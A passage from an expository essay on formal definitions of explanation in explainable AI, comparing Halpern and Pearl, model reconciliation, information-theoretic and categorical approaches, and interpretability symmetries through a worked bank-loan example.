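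Halpern and Pearl also do not require an explanation to be true. If another applicant had high debt and a good income but knew neither score, "your income is low" would meet all four conditions for him. They point out that the definition could easily require the explanation to hold in the actual context. Anyone using the definition to check refusal letters would have to add this requirement, or false letters would pass.

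### How later versions treat two sufficient causes

Whether the applicant should hear one reason or two depends on a detail in the definition of cause. The 2005 version allows other facts to be changed when testing for a cause, so we can imagine a higher income when testing the debt. A later version only allows other facts to be held at their actual values. Removing the debt while income stays low would not change the outcome, and neither would raising the income while the debt remains. Halpern (2024), in *Mathematical Explanations*, accepts the consequence in a similar case, in which lightning and an arsonist's match would each have been enough to start a forest fire. Neither is a cause by itself, and the cause is the two together.

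His definition of explanation changes to match. Only one of the facts in the explanation has to be *part* of a cause, and setting the explanation's facts to the values it gives must lead to the event in every context the person considers possible. For the applicant, "your debt is high" still explains the refusal, because it is part of the cause in (1, 1) and high debt leads to refusal whatever her income is. For the officer, "her debt is high" now counts as an explanation, but a *trivial* one, because he already knows it.

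When Miller combines the later definition of cause with the original four conditions, debt alone is no longer a cause in (1, 1), so it fails EX2. The shortest explanation that meets all four conditions is now the pair.

| Version | Explanation for the applicant, who knows neither score | Explanation for the officer, who knows the debt score |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Pearl | High debt, or low income, but not the pair | Low income |
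| Halpern | High debt, or low income, but not the pair | Low income; high debt is a trivial explanation |
| Miller | High debt and low income together | High debt and low income together |

Miller's version gives the applicant the pair of facts she needs, but it also tells the officer what he already knows. In an example about classifying spiders and insects, Miller writes that someone who knows one fact of such a pair need only hear the other. This is sensible, but his conditions do not allow it, because the second fact alone would still not count as a cause. None of the three versions suits both the applicant and the officer. In the loan example, adding a rule to Miller's conditions to leave out whatever the person already knows would solve this.

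An explanation can depend as much on what the person is unsure about as on what she knows. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) illustrates this with Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. If the explainee knows that both rocks would hit at the same moment, she can explain the broken bottle by either throw. If she thinks that either rock might have hit first, in one set of contexts she has to cite both throws, because neither throw is a cause in every context where that throw occurs. Similarly, a bank's program might stop at the first problem it finds. If it checks debt first, it never checks the income of a heavily indebted applicant. Someone who does not know the order of the checks may need to hear about both problems, even though every order leads to the same decisions.

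### When the person does not know the rule

The example so far assumed that the applicant knows how the bank decides, but few applicants do. Halpern and Pearl also give a more general definition for people who are unsure about the causal model. In this definition, *K* contains pairs of a model and a context, and an explanation can include information about the model as well as facts about the case.

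Suppose the applicant thinks the bank might refuse anyone with either problem (the OR rule) or only people with both (the AND rule). An explanation does not have to tell her which rule the bank uses. High debt is a cause of her refusal under both, so "your debt is high" meets all the conditions by itself. If she also thinks the bank might consider only income, the explanation has to exclude that possibility. The minimality condition then favours the weakest statement that does so, which is roughly "the bank takes debt into account, and yours is high". She still would not know whether paying off her debts would be enough. The definition is flawed because it aims to give a person enough information to identify a cause, when she wants enough to know what to change.

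Another limitation is that these models cannot represent people who have the information but cannot work out what follows from it. In these models a person knows everything that is true in all the contexts she considers possible, so she knows all of mathematics. Halpern asks why 4373 is the sum of two squares. A good answer for people who know Fermat's two-squares theorem is that 4373 is a prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, since by that theorem all such primes are sums of two squares. But this fact is true in every possible context, so by the usual definition everyone already knows it and it cannot explain anything. Halpern therefore lets people consider *impossible* models, including some in which 4373 is not prime.

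The same problem would arise for researchers who have all of a neural network's weights but still do not understand it, because an ideal reasoner with those weights would need no explanation. A definition that allowed impossible models would cover these researchers, but someone would have to specify which mistakes they might make.

Some explanations are only probably right. In Halpern and Pearl's example, Victoria has a tan, and "She went to the Canary Islands" does not fully explain it, because she might have had cloudy weather there and gone to a tanning salon. If the explainee thinks there is a 90% chance that it was sunny, given the holiday and the tan, the trip is a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9. Halpern and Pearl also rank explanations by how probable the explainee considers them. For an applicant who thinks she is badly paid but careful with money, "your income is low"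 would therefore rank above "your debt is high", although both are true. This criterion is close to plausibility, and a bank would score better on it by telling people what they expect to hear. Halpern and Pearl recognise that an explanation's probability can conflict with its other virtues and say they have no way to resolve this.

They also give no method for finding out what *K* contains. In an example, the theorist stipulates it. A bank could approximate it from records of which pages an officer has opened or which letters a customer has received, though these records don't prove that anyone read them.

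### A mental model that is wrong

Representing a person's beliefs as a set of possible situations works well when the person is uncertain, but less well when they are mistaken. The customer adviser, for example, is wrongly certain that the bank ignores income. Low income doesn't cause a refusal in any situation he considers possible, so under Halpern and Pearl's definition it cannot explain the refusal to him. He has to change his belief about the bank's rule before he can learn from the true explanation.

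Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan and colleagues proposed a framework for this in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). It comes from automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal at the lowest cost. The planner has a model of what each action requires, changes and costs. The person who sees the plan has her own model, and the plan may look wasteful or impossible to her. Write *M* for the planner's model, *H* for the person's model and π for the plan. An explanation is a set *E* of corrections such that

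- every correction in *E* replaces something in *H* with what *M* contains, and
- π is optimal in the corrected model, *H* + *E*.

The shortest such set is a *minimally complete* explanation. Suppose a program advises the applicant to pay off her debts, take a second job and then apply. She shares the adviser's belief but sees no point in the second job, because in her model the bank would approve her once the debts were gone. The explanation only needs to tell her that approval also requires an income that is not low. She may also be wrong about the bank's opening hours, but the explanation leaves that out because correcting it would not affect whether the plan looks right.

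The shortest explanation can fail when the person later learns another true fact. Suppose the bank would accept a guarantor in place of a higher income, but finding one would take her more effort than the second job. She does not know that guarantors are allowed, and wrongly thinks that finding one would be easy. After the correction about income, the plan looks right to her. If she then learns that the bank accepts guarantors, the plan will look wrong again, because she still underestimates the effort of finding one. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer kind of explanation, after which no further true correction can make the plan look worse than an alternative. Here it would include the effort of finding a guarantor.

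Of these frameworks, this one comes closest to the idea that an explanation should change the explainee's mental model. It can correct false beliefs, and it accounts for why a good explanation for one person may be useless for another. But the process stops once the plan looks right under the person's model, which is a narrow test of understanding. She may still be wrong about the bank in every respect that does not affect this plan, and she may discover this only when she needs a different one. Corrections must also match the planner's model. Otherwise, the program could make any plan look right by giving her a suitable false belief, much as a letter about an unstable job history can make a refusal look reasonable.

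The greatest practical difficulty is obtaining *H*, the person's model. The original framework assumes that the planner already has it, in the same formal language as its own. In 2018 Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Subbarao Kambhampati relaxed this assumption by allowing the planner to mark some of the person's beliefs as uncertain. It can then look for an explanation that works for every model she might have, although this means telling some people what they already know. It can also ask her questions to narrow the possibilities, which is a small step towards updating its model of her in conversation. The designers still have to write down the range of beliefs she might hold, and that range will leave out any misconception they didn't think of.

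### Background knowledge as a quantity of information

Alexander Jung and Pedro Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, do not try to describe a person's beliefs one by one. They represent her background knowledge by a variable *u* and measure how much an explanation *e* tells her about the model's output *ŷ* beyond what *u* does. The measure is conditional mutual information:

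*I*(*e*; *ŷ* | *u*) = *H*(*ŷ* | *u*) − *H*(*ŷ* | *u*, *e*).

Here *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is already certain has an entropy of 0. The formula subtracts the uncertainty that remains after the explanation from the uncertainty before it, on average over many cases.

Suppose all four kinds of applicant are equally common. The bank refuses three of the four, and the uncertainty about its decision is about 0.81 bits. Someone who learns an applicant's debt score knows the decision if debt is high (it is a refusal). If debt is not high, the decision depends on income and is as uncertain as a coin toss. Half the applicants are in each group, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, and the debt score provides

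0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits.

By symmetry, the income score also provides 0.31 bits to someone who knows neither score. A loan officer who always sees the debt score first has 0.5 bits of uncertainty left. Repeating the debt score gives him 0 bits, while the income score gives him 0.5. The best explanation therefore depends on the explainee, and unlike Halpern and Pearl's definition, the measure quantifies how much better one explanation is than another.

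But these are averages over all applicants, and the results for one applicant can be quite different. The officer knows that this applicant's debt is high, so he is already certain that the model refuses her. He learns nothing more about the decision from her low income, although under Halpern and Pearl's definition it is the only explanation he can receive. Jung and Nardelli measure what helps someone predict the output, whereas Halpern and Pearl look for causes that the person doesn't yet know.

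An applicant who writes to the bank after a refusal is in a similar position to the officer. She already knows the output, so an explanation can't reduce her uncertainty about it. The measure suits someone who will see many cases and has to predict the model's outputs, like the participants in a simulatability test. In both the measure and those tests, the most informative message about an output is the output itself, so one has to restrict what counts as an explanation, for instance to a few of the input features.

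The measure also can't distinguish the bank's actual rule from the AND rule. If the bank refused only applicants with both problems, it would refuse one in four instead of three in four, but the entropy would still be 0.81 bits and each score would still provide 0.31 bits. The SHAP scores of ½ and ½ couldn't distinguish the two rules either.

The description of the person can come from data. With enough examples that record the model's output, the possible explanations and some measure of what the user knew, researchers can estimate the formula without knowing how the user's mind works. But *u* contains only what the researchers recorded. A variable for "has seen the debt score" would have the same value for an officer who understood the score and one who misread it.

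### What the person wants to do

In *The Explanation Game* (2020), David Watson and Luciano Floridi include the person's aims in their formal definition of explanation. Two players, Alice and Bob, work together to explain a model's prediction to Alice. She specifies a contrast, a level of detail and a language for the answer. Bob offers candidate explanations, and if they don't satisfy her, she can change her request and play another round. They judge the candidates by accuracy (agreement with the model), simplicity (having few parts) and relevance (usefulness for Alice's decision).

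Watson and Floridi do not combine the criteria into one score. They look for the *Pareto frontier*, which consists of the explanations that no other candidate beats on one criterion while at least equalling them on the others. Take three candidates for the refused applicant:

- "The bank refuses everyone" is right for three of the four kinds of applicant and contains no conditions.
- "The bank refuses you if your debt is high" is also right for three of the four and contains one condition.
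- "The bank refuses you if your debt is high or your income is low" is always right and contains two conditions.

The absurd claim that the bank refuses everyone is as accurate as the adviser's rule and shorter, so only relevance can favour the rule. Watson and Floridi base relevance on the benefit Alice can expect from acting on the explanation. If she estimates that benefit from what the explanation leads her to believe, the adviser's rule scores well and stays on the frontier, because she expects a loan for merely paying off her debts. If Bob calculates what would really happen, the rule scores lower than the claim that the bank refuses everyone, because Alice would put in a great deal of effort and get no loan, while the claim would not have led her to waste that effort. Relevance can therefore identify a misleading explanation, but only if somebody compares the explainee's plans with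 the model.

The full rule is on the frontier in either case because it is the only completely accurate candidate. Simpler rules may be on it too, so Alice has to decide how much accuracy to trade for simplicity. It seems right to leave this choice to her, at least when she understands what she is giving up. An applicant who chooses the shorter rule because it is easier to remember may not realise that it gives the wrong result for her next application.

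In the game, Alice provides the information about herself and can revise it after seeing what Bob offers. This is more realistic than assuming she knows from the start which contrast or level of detail she needs. A bank that automated Bob's part would still have to learn her aims. It could easily assume that every refused applicant wants to reapply, when some want to complain.

### Definitions that list the audience, the language and the purpose

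Other definitions mention the explainee but don't describe her in detail. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) calls a representation of some information an explanation *for a target group* if processing it makes any representative member of that group understand the thing to be explained. Its example is a navigation system that directs a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because of an accident. The traffic message log contains this reason, but only an engineer could read it, so the log is an explanation for engineers. A symbol on the map with the same information would be an explanation for ordinary drivers.

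The "representative" member allows for exceptions. The symbol can still be an explanation for drivers in general even if one driver has never learned to read maps. This makes sense for a manufacturer, which cannot test every customer. It works less well for the driver who cannot read the map, or for an applicant whom the bank owes an explanation as an individual.

Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues, in *Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, use a function instead. *I*ₐ(*X*) is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how easily an agent *A*, human or software, can interpret an object *X*. Explaining means turning *X* into another object, *X*′, with

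*I*ₐ(*X*′) > *I*ₐ(*X*)

for some agent. To prevent people from replacing a complicated model with a simple but unrelated one, Ciatto and colleagues also require the two to behave almost identically on the chosen data. The OR rule meets this condition as an explanation of the program that adds up points, because it always gives the same decision and most people would find it easier to follow.

Ciatto and colleagues concede that the number may be impossible to observe, because other agents' minds are often inaccessible, but they say they only need to know which of two objects is easier for *A*. That ranking is also a claim about *A*'s mind, and somebody has to ask or test her to establish it. The inequality is a clear way to write that the OR rule is easier for the applicant, but it is not evidence that the rule is easier for her.

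*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. A model is *explainable* if some representation of it is accurate, is in a language the audience understands, and achieves the purpose. The paper divides explanations into a hypothesis, which is a claim about what a part of the model does, and evidence that the claim is correct. The hypothesis and the evidence can suit different readers. For the loan, the hypothesis might be "either problem leads to a refusal", which the applicant can use, and the evidence might be a table of all four kinds of applicant, which the auditor can check.

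They represent the model as a graph of calculations and require a verified hypothesis for every part and for every way the parts combine. An account of the loan model that covered debt and income separately would be incomplete until it also stated that either one is enough. By this standard, feature scores are at most evidence, because they are not hypotheses about how the model behaves. This explains what is wrong with the ½ and ½ scores better than any of the frameworks that describe the explainee in more detail.

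The audience gets no comparable treatment. The formal test requires that hypotheses be comprehensible to humans and that the intended audience accept the verification methods as adequate. Merry and colleagues compare the second requirement to peer review, where standards differ by discipline. The comparison works for auditors and engineers, but bank customers have no shared standards for testing models, and some might accept a method that does not work. It would be safer to let the audience decide which language it understands and let people who know the model decide what counts as a test.

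Leue and colleagues revised their definition in a similar direction in 2026. Their final version requires *provably correct* information that *measurably* contributes to a representative person's understanding. This prevents almost any helpful statement from counting as an explanation, but it may exclude too much. For example, LIME only estimated that a classifier relied on the word "Posting", but this was still a good explanation of a fault. It is also unclear whether "measurably" means that someone has measured the contribution or only that someone could.

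| Definition | How it represents the person | What else it names | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohlender and Köhl | Representative of a target group | Information and the form it takes | She understands |
| Ciatto and colleagues | Agent with a degree of ease for each object | Similar behaviour on chosen data | The new object is easier for her |
| Merry and colleagues | Audience | Language, purpose | She understands the language, the account is accurate, and it achieves the purpose |
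| Leue and colleagues | Representative of a target group | Context, goal | Correct information measurably helps her understand |

Bohlender and Köhl anticipate the objection that these definitions only move the problem from what an explanation is to what understanding is. They answer that understanding is easier to study, because psychologists already work on it and different groups can say what makes them understand. They add that feeling that one understands is not enough. This is a fair defence of the definition as a guide to research, but a weaker defence of it as a definition, because the groups who have the authority to say what makes them understand can also be wrong about it.

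One way to see how much a parameter contributes is to change its value and see whether the result changes. In Halpern and Pearl's definition, adding the debt score to what the officer knows changes the explanation from either fact to "low income", and anyone can check the steps. If "applicant" becomes "auditor" in the definition by Merry and colleagues, we can't tell how the explanation changes until somebody finds out what auditors understand. "Context" is vaguer still. Leue and colleagues include the people involved, the surroundings, the time and the systems themselves in it, and say that the goal might belong there too, so the term is too broad to help predict anything.

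Including the audience as a parameter in the definition is still useful. A bank that calls its credit model explainable then has to say whether it means explainable to its engineers or to its customers, and a regulator can ask for evidence about that group. Frameworks that calculate an answer have less of an advantage here than they seem to, because they calculate it for an explainee whom the theorist has invented. *GFGE*, which uses the question, audience and context to guide the choice of an explanation, treats the recipient's understanding as an empirical question and does not claim that following the procedure will produce it.

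Leue and colleagues want the system to model the representative person, itself and the context. They believe a designed system can have a provably correct model of itself, but acknowledge that models of the context, which includes the person, involve idealisation. Formal work on inference equivariance addresses part of this difficulty by examining whether the person's reasoning and the model's lead to matching conclusions. It still needs an account of the terms she reasons in. For the loan, that could mean finding out whether an applicant with a mortgage but no other borrowing would describe her debt as "high".

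## Formal definitions based on translating between model and person

An applicant can know the bank's rule and still predict its decision wrongly. If she has a mortgage and no other borrowing, she may consider her debt normal while the bank's program scores it as high. She then applies the correct rule to the wrong description of herself and expects approval. Pietro Barbiero, Francesco Giannini, Stefano Fioravanti and others have built a series of definitions around the translation between a model's terms and a person's. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects and the arrows between them, but the main ideas can be explained with small tables and a few symbols.

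### Explanations as sentences in a vocabulary

Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023), in *Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI*, wanted to give XAI the precise definition of "explanation" that they thought it lacked. They start with a learning system made of two operations. The model takes an input and some parameters and produces an output. The optimiser compares this output with the right answer and changes the parameters. An explainable system has an *explainer* in place of the plain model:

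η: *X* × *P* → *Y* × *E*.

So η takes an input from *X* and parameters from *P* and produces an output in *Y* and an explanation in *E*.

To define what *E* contains, they borrow from institution theory, which Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall developed for comparing logical languages. A *signature* is a vocabulary, such as a list of names and properties. *Sentences* combine the words of a signature according to the rules of some logic. An explanation can be *syntactic* (a set of sentences) or *semantic* (a model of those sentences). Here "model" is used as in logic, to mean an interpretation that gives the words concrete objects or values.

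For the loan, the signature might contain "debt is high", "income is low" and "refuse". A syntactic explanation would be the sentence "refuse if and only if debt is high or income is low". A semantic explanation would be a table showing the decision for each of the four kinds of applicant.

On this account, most XAI methods give semantic explanations. Grad-CAM, for example, colours the parts of a picture that mattered most for a classifier's output. Its vocabulary has a name for each pixel and a single property, *S*, for "salient". The sentence behind the coloured picture is

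*S*(*p*₁) ∧ *S*(*p*₂) ∧ …,

with one statement for each salient pixel, and the colours supply the values. LIME's bar charts have the same form, with features instead of pixels. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the two methods have equal expressive power if there are as many features as pixels, and that a heat map could become a bar chart without any change in its truth.

Their approach helps explain why the scores of ½ for debt and ½ for income fit an AND rule as well as the bank's OR rule. A vocabulary with only the property "relevant" and a name for each input can express only that debt is relevant to the refusal and income is relevant to it. The scores add degrees of relevance, but the vocabulary has no word for "or", so a clearer chart would not help distinguish the two rules.

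Barbiero and colleagues also say that user studies comparing such charts assess the charts and not the explanations. This is a fair warning against trying to fix a poor vocabulary with better graphics. But the applicant always sees the sentences in some presented form, and the sentences' expressive power doesn't determine how much of their content she takes in.

### What a change of vocabulary preserves

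A translation φ between signatures replaces the words of one vocabulary with words of another. Barbiero and colleagues rely on a result from Alfred Tarski and from Goguen and Burstall, that such a change of notation does not affect truth. Let *e* be a sentence in the old vocabulary and *M*′ a situation described in the new one. Then

*M*′ makes φ(*e*) true if and only if *M*′, read back into the old vocabulary through φ, makes *e* true.

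For example, if φ translates "debt is high" into the German "die Schulden sind hoch", the German sentence is true in a situation exactly when translating that situation back into English makes the English sentence true.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the situation is "read back" through the same translation. Suppose a translator swaps the two grounds for refusal, so that "debt is high" becomes the German for "income is low" and vice versa. The condition still holds. For an applicant whose only problem is her income, the German translation of "debt is high" is true, and reading the situation back through the same swap makes "debt is high" true as well, even though her debt is not high. The result protects against inconsistent relabelling but doesn't ensure that a word refers to the same thing for the reader as for the writer.

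A translation that preserves truth also doesn't ensure that the reader understands. It could turn "debt is high" into "condition 17 holds". In one version of the 2023 paper, Barbiero and colleagues say they will formalise "understanding" as a translation between signatures. In another, they say only that such translations pave the way for studying communication and understanding between explainable learning systems, and they leave the definition of "understandability" to future work. The more modest version is better, because a dictionary can translate terms without anyone understanding them.

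In the conference version of *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, Giannini, Fioravanti and colleagues (2024) hope that a common formal language will help computer scientists work with cognitive scientists. Their abstract mentions neither grounding nor exchange between explainer and explainee. Later work has dealt only with the relation between explanation and model. In *Categorical Explaining Functors*, Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues (2025) use functors, which are mappings that preserve how operations combine, to keep logical explanations coherent. According to *Logic Explanation of AI Classifiers by Categorical Explaining Functors* (2025), such an approach considerably reduced contradictory or unfaithful explanations on an artificial benchmark.

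The categorical definition therefore captures one small part of the claim that explanation is social. It reflects the fact that an explanation is always in some language and that different people may need different languages, but it does not represent the explainee.

### Inference equivariance

Formal definitions began to include the person in 2025. In *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025) proposed a practical test, in the spirit of Alan Turing's test for intelligence, under which a system is interpretable to a user if the user can interact with it and accurately forecast its outputs. Their example is Donald Duck, who is cold and has lost the manual for his thermostat. The thermostat has a wheel with eight positions and a display that goes from 0 to 10. He turns the wheel to 6, and some time later the display reads 1 and he is sweating. He infers that a higher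 position gives more heat and a lower reading. He then tries position 4, expecting to be comfortable. He is, and the display now reads 2.

Donald can reach this conclusion in two ways. He can let the thermostat respond and translate its reading of 2 into "comfortable", or he can translate position 4 into "medium heat" and work out for himself that medium heat is comfortable. Barbiero and colleagues call the agreement between the two results inference equivariance.

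Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turned this into a definition. Let *m* be the model, *h* the person's own way of reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's terms into hers. The model is interpretable for her through τ if

τ(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(τ(*x*)) for every input *x*.

On the left, the model produces its output and somebody translates it. On the right, somebody translates the input and the person draws her own conclusion.

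Their example is a function with two inputs, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and one output, *Y*, applied to pictures of the digits 0 and 1. At first we know only the numbers. Then we guess that *X*₁ = 1 means the digit is a one, that *X*₂ = 1 means it is red, and that *Y* = 1 means it is even. A zero that is not red gives this diagram:

| | Input | | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | (*X*₁, *X*₂) = (0, 0) | → *m* → | *Y* = 1 |
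| | ↓ τ | | ↓ τ |
| **Person** | (one, red) = (no, no) | → *h* → | even = yes |

If we go along the top and then down, the function gives 1, which we translate as "even". If we go down and then along the bottom, we learn that the digit is not a one and not red, so it must be a zero, which we know is even. Both routes lead to "even", so mathematicians say that the diagram *commutes*.

It also commutes for the other two pictures in the example. A red zero has inputs (0, 1) and output 1, so both routes lead to "even". A one that is not red has inputs (1, 0) and output 0, so both lead to "not even". The example contains no red one, with inputs (1, 1), so the three successes do not rule out that the function gives 1 for it. If it did, the top route would lead to "even" and the bottom route to "not even", and our guess about what the function does would be wrong.

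The definition is close to a simulatability test, but it makes the translation between model and person explicit. The applicant with the mortgage reasons correctly and the model applies its rule correctly, but the diagram fails because she and the bank mean different things by "high debt". A test that gave participants the scores already worked out would not detect this mismatch.

Barbiero and colleagues point out that interpretability also comes in degrees, because a diagram may commute for some inputs and not for others. If *h* is the adviser's rule, "refuse if debt is high", the diagram commutes for three of the four kinds of applicant. A refused applicant might need it to commute only for cases near her own, including those she could reach by paying off her debts.

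Much of XAI relies on a simpler model that stands in for the original, so there are two diagrams to check, one for the translation between the original and its substitute and one for the translation between the substitute and the person. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that adding an explanation to a finished model complicates interpretability instead of simplifying it. This is right about what has to be proved, but in practice a person who can't follow the original at all may gladly accept two imperfect translations.

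### Why the check grows so fast, and how concepts shorten it

Establishing that the diagram commutes everywhere requires trying every possible combination of inputs. With *D* yes-or-no inputs there are 2ᴰ combinations, so each further input doubles the work. A black-and-white picture of 10 × 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possibilities. Barbiero and colleagues mistakenly say that this is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The usual estimate for atoms is around 10⁸⁰, which would take a picture of 17 × 17 pixels to exceed. The error hardly affects their argument, since 2¹⁰⁰ checks at a billion per second would still take some 40 trillion years.

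Their remedy is to find a smaller set of variables *C* between the input and the output. It has to meet two conditions, which use the same measure of information as Jung and Nardelli:

- *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X*), so *C* contains about as much information about the output as the whole input does.
- *I*(*Y*; *X*ⱼ | *C*) = 0 for every input *X*ⱼ outside *C*, so once we know *C*, nothing else in the input tells us more about the output.

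Suppose the bank's form has twenty yes-or-no questions, and the program uses the answers only to score debt and income. There are over a million ways to fill in the form but only four combinations of the two scores, so checking those four covers every form. In the digit example, three comparisons (for "one", "red" and "even") cover all pictures with the same values. Comparing pixel by pixel would take 32 × 32 = 1,024 steps and cover only identical pictures.

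The work still doubles with each additional concept, and thirty concepts have more than a billion combinations. Barbiero and colleagues therefore recommend building models from small parts with few inputs each. If the thirty concepts form ten groups of three, and each group gives one intermediate yes-or-no result, the groups require 10 × 2³ = 80 checks. Combining the ten results requires another 2¹⁰ = 1,024, for a total of 1,104.

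A design can also limit how much a person has to consider at once. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* gives the example of Donald, whose thermostat has 100 knobs, an unknown selection of which controls the temperature on any given day. A thermostat with 365 knobs would be easier for him if only one worked each day and a light showed which one. The device as a whole is no simpler, but he only has to deal with one knob a day.

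Using concepts reduces the loan model to four checks, but these cover only the step from the scores to the decision. They miss the mistake of the applicant with the mortgage, who goes wrong in the earlier step, from her figures to "high debt". The second condition can also fail without anyone noticing. If two applicants have the same debt and income scores but the bank's program treats them differently because of their postcodes, information about the decision has bypassed the concepts. Barbiero and colleagues call this task leakage and note that it can make a model more accurate when its concepts are incomplete. However, the table of four rows then no longer describes how the bank decides.

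### Concepts and sound translations

For the check to mean anything, the person and the model have to use their terms for the same things. Barbiero and colleagues define a concept so that this becomes testable. They take a set of objects and a set of sentences, and record which sentences are true of which objects:

| Object | "red" | "one, and not a fruit" | "zero" | "even" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
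| Red 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 0 in another colour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Red 0 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in another colour | No | Yes | No | No |
| Red fruit | Yes | No | No | No |

Two functions connect the sentences with the objects. For a set of sentences *T*, β(*T*) is the set of all objects of which every sentence in *T* is true. For a set of objects *M*, γ(*M*) is the set of all sentences that are true of every object in *M*. A concept is a pair (*T*, *M*) such that

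*M* = β(*T*) and *T* = γ(*M*).

The sentence "red" is true of the red 1, the red 0 and the red fruit, and it is the only sentence true of all three. The pair made up of these objects and "red" is therefore *closed*, which makes it a concept. If we drop the fruit, the pair is no longer closed, because "red" is still true of the fruit.

Adding sentences makes a concept narrower. The red 0 is the only object for which "red" and "zero" are both true. Barbiero and colleagues present this object and these two sentences as a more specific concept, but by their own definition the sentences must also include "even", since the red 0 is even. A concept in this sense depends on the collection of objects. Among these five, every zero is even and every even thing is a zero, so no concept can contain one word without the other.

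A translation is sound if it preserves closure on the same objects, which means that the old word and the new one apply to exactly the same things. Translating "red" as "rubrum", the Latin for red, is sound because both words apply to the red 1, the red 0 and the red fruit, and to nothing else in the table. Translating "red" as "unum", the Latin for one, is unsound because "unum" applies to the 1 that is not red and doesn't apply to the red 0.

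Barbiero and colleagues sometimes state the condition more loosely, saying that any object that satisfies a sentence should also satisfy its translation. That would be too weak. It would allow "high debt" to be translated as "debt", since everyone with high debt has debt, and the bank might then tell an applicant that it refuses anybody who owes money. Closure excludes this translation because "debt" also applies to people who owe very little.

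Whether a translation is sound depends on which objects one compares. If everyone in the bank's files had either both high debt and low income or neither, the two terms would describe exactly the same people. Each would be a sound translation of the other until someone applied who had only one of the problems. A bank that wanted to test its vocabulary on customers would have to include such cases, real or invented.

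A person can predict every decision a model makes and still misunderstand what its labels mean. Suppose a programmer has mixed up two labels in the bank's program, so that the variable named "high debt" records low income and the one named "low income" records high debt. The OR rule gives the same result when the two are swapped, so every decision is still correct, and a person who trusts the labels still predicts them all. Yet the program would tell an applicant with a good salary and large debts that her income is too low.

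Barbiero and colleagues describe a similar case with digits. A model has a variable named "unum" that is on for zeros and another named "nulla" that is on for ones, yet it still gets every answer about even numbers right. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The remedy is to compare the variables with examples of known meaning and then swap the labels, or to fix the meanings before training. Someone therefore has to look at the objects as well as the outputs. The symbol grounding problem is the problem of how words come to stand for things, and the definition of a concept depends on a solution to it.

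### Four symmetries

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) combines these conditions and adds one about how the person reasons. It defines a symmetry as a transformation that leaves some structure unchanged, and an interpretable model as one that satisfies four symmetries for a given user.

| Symmetry | What it requires | How it might fail in the loan example |
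|---|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | The person can predict the model's outputs | The adviser expects approval for someone whose only problem is low income |
| Information invariance | The model keeps only the information it needs for its output | To predict a decision, she has to consider all twenty answers on the form |
| Concept-closure invariance | The model's terms apply to the same things as the person's | The bank counts a mortgage as high debt and the applicant doesn't |
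| Structural invariance | The model is of a kind that the person can reason about | The decision depends on a combination that she has no way of representing |

An example with two users shows how structural invariance works. In a loan setting, imagine that the bank usually sends an application to a senior officer if it has exactly one of the two problems. With neither or both, a referral is unlikely. Write *x*₁ = 1 for high debt and *x*₂ = 1 for low income. The model computes the score

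α(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂) + β

and turns it into a probability of referral. The score is β for an applicant with neither problem, α + β for either problem alone, and β again for both.

The student in the example can only think in sums of the form *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*. To match the applicants who have neither problem or just one, she needs *b* = β and *w*₁ = *w*₂ = α. Her sum for an applicant with both problems is then 2α + β instead of β, so no choice of weights matches all four cases. She can memorise the exception, but she can't express it in the terms she thinks in. The researcher can also use an extra term, *a*₃ · max{0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1}, which is zero unless both problems are present. Setting *a*₃ = −2α lets the researcher match all four cases. The same model is therefore interpretable for the researcher but not for the student.

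Barbiero and colleagues conclude that a user's ability to predict outputs is "essential (but not enough)" for a model to be interpretable. "Not enough" fits the experiments in which people predicted a model well but missed its errors, and the case of the mixed-up labels. "Essential" needs qualifying, because a refused applicant could understand why a complicated model refused her without being able to predict its decisions for other people. Partial or local equivariance allows for this, as long as nobody calls the whole model interpretable for her.

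Barbiero and colleagues present it as a hypothesis, not a theorem, that the four symmetries are sufficient. They answer the objection that other properties might matter too by saying that researchers can derive many familiar properties from the four, and can add or refine symmetries if a new property does not fit. That is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but it makes the claim that four are enough hard to refute. For now, the list is most useful for finding gaps in existing research. For example, they say that research on concept-based models has focused more on matching human terms than on whether people can follow the steps from concepts to outputs. They think mechanistic interpretability has the opposite weakness, because it finds concepts that don't match human ones, and too many for people to take in.

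They also disqualify whole approaches. Feature attributions fail because they work on the original inputs and don't guarantee a smaller set of variables that contains everything relevant. Decision trees fail if their questions are about single pixels. By this standard, LIME did not make the newsgroup classifier interpretable, which seems correct, since nobody could have predicted all of the classifier's outputs from the words LIME displayed. But LIME did reveal that the classifier relied on the word "Posting", so an explanation can be useful even if the model remains uninterpretable.

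### Some tests of the definitions

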